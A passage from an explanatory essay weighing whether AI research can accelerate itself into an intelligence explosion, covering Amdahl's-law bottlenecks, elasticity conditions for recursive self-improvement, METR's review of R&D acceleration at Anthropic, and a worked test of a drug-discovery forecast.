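More recent forecasts rely on AI's success in mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. He argues that in both fields, persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas can solve many neglected problems. The comparison has limits. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried. Also, while a computer can quickly check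 a formal proof, an AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works at full scale.

Tests of this kind can delay progress even when no computation is intractable. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, published in November 2025, divides the obstacles in science and engineering into deep intelligence, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. He expects AI to help mainly with the first two. He then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole job is faster by a factor of

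1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI makes 40 per cent of the work 90 times faster, the whole job is only about 1.65 times faster, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup couldn't exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the work that AI speeds up.

| Field | Share of the work that AI can speed up | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 90 per cent | 10 times |
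| Commercial aviation | 30 per cent | about 1.4 times |

The shares are Duraisamy's guesses, and he notes that they might change, since a better AI could design better experiments. But the formula separates obstacles that the sceptical argument combines. A PSPACE-hard problem can take too long to solve even when the computer already has all the information it needs. When a drug developer waits for patients' results, the information does not yet exist. Duraisamy estimates that AlphaFold depended on data that took biologists perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to produce. An airline waiting for new aircraft already has a finished design, but a factory still has to build them.

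### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

For Good's prediction to hold, an AI must help build its successor, and each improvement must speed up later improvements enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

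Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same level of capability. A affects the rate of new improvements in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. A higher A also produces more capable AI, which helps researchers make discoveries. If every other input stays fixed, such as the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute, the acceleration sustains itself when

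(direct effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of AI capability on new improvements) × (effect of A on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, so the condition means that raising A by 1 per cent must speed up new improvements by more than 1 per cent. If the total stays at 1, A grows exponentially. If it stays at 2, A would reach infinity in a finite time. If it stays at ½, A grows without limit, but only as the square of time, so its percentage growth keeps slowing. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion without stopping progress. Economists have found that the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more research.

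Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be, but it has been getting stronger, and the researchers do not rule out that the acceleration will soon sustain itself. They call the estimate a rough calculation from limited data.

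Less than two weeks later, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, in which its models succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80 per cent at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, whereas the general trend in benchmark scores would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could achieve that rate on tasks of about four hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Benchmark results are more favourable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 per cent success to nearly perfect scores in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research from its code and data.

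In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), following an 11-week review of internal data and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

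The estimate depends heavily on the method. Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence.

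Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges the problem in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

Even if progress has doubled in speed, the acceleration may not sustain itself. AI tools could make researchers twice as productive once and then bring no further gain. Anthropic's compute also kept growing, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' condition assumes fixed compute. To test the condition, researchers would need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but according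 to Infobae, METR is not confident in this conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a loop could strengthen for a while and then weaken. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, the total compute can fall by at most half, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. A program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement in AI makes later research more productive. A long delay slows the loop even when each round brings a large gain.

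AI could also improve quickly at AI research and slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy, which may require data that algorithms cannot replace. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise questions whether automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field, because automated researchers would still depend on slow contact with real-world problems.

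Other economists have tried to measure the returns to AI research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that fully automated research could improve software fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. Both sides estimate the same elasticities from sparse data.

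Complexity theory can't settle the disagreement. Its results concern arbitrarily large instances of a defined problem, whereas the condition for acceleration depends on how productive research is at its present level. Developers have also made progress on parts of AI development that are well-defined hard problems. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete when the number of inputs can grow. Developers still train networks with billions of parameters, because they don't need the best possible weights.

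### Testing one forecast

In April 2025 Hassabis told *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. That forecast covers too many problems to assess at once. A narrower one is that within ten years AI will quickly find an effective drug for most diseases in which blocking a single known protein would help.

The forecast combines two problems. A chemist has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, and then a company has to show that the molecule is safe and works in patients. Only the first resembles the problems in hardness proofs.

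By a common estimate, about 10⁶⁰ small molecules could serve as drugs. Checking them all would be like a brute-force search over 199 yes-or-no variables, which would take far more energy than the Earth receives from the sun in a year. But hardness results describe how the work grows as instances get larger, and chemists don't need drugs with ever more atoms, so these results don't apply directly.

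**Must the answer be exact?** Finding the molecule that binds most strongly would mean ruling out all the others, and nobody knows how to do that. But a drug only has to bind strongly enough, and many molecules may do so. In 2019 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues scored 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor by computer, then had about 550 of them made and tested. They found one that bound extremely strongly, although they had scored only a negligible fraction of the 10⁶⁰ possible molecules.

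**Does the forecast concern the worst case or a typical one?** The forecast covers only "most diseases", so it allows for AI failing on some proteins. Human proteins, unlike ciphers, were not designed to defeat a search program. But some have no suitable pocket for a drug, and current models often make mistakes on others that differ from anything in the training data. The forecast is therefore more plausible for familiar kinds of protein.

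**Can anyone check the answer?** A laboratory can usually measure in days or weeks whether a molecule binds to its target, so an AI system can make many wrong guesses and still find one that does. Checking that a drug is safe and effective takes years of clinical trials. If finding a molecule takes four years and testing it takes eight, an AI that found one instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, so an AI that chose better candidates could greatly increase the number of new drugs each year, though each would still need years of testing.
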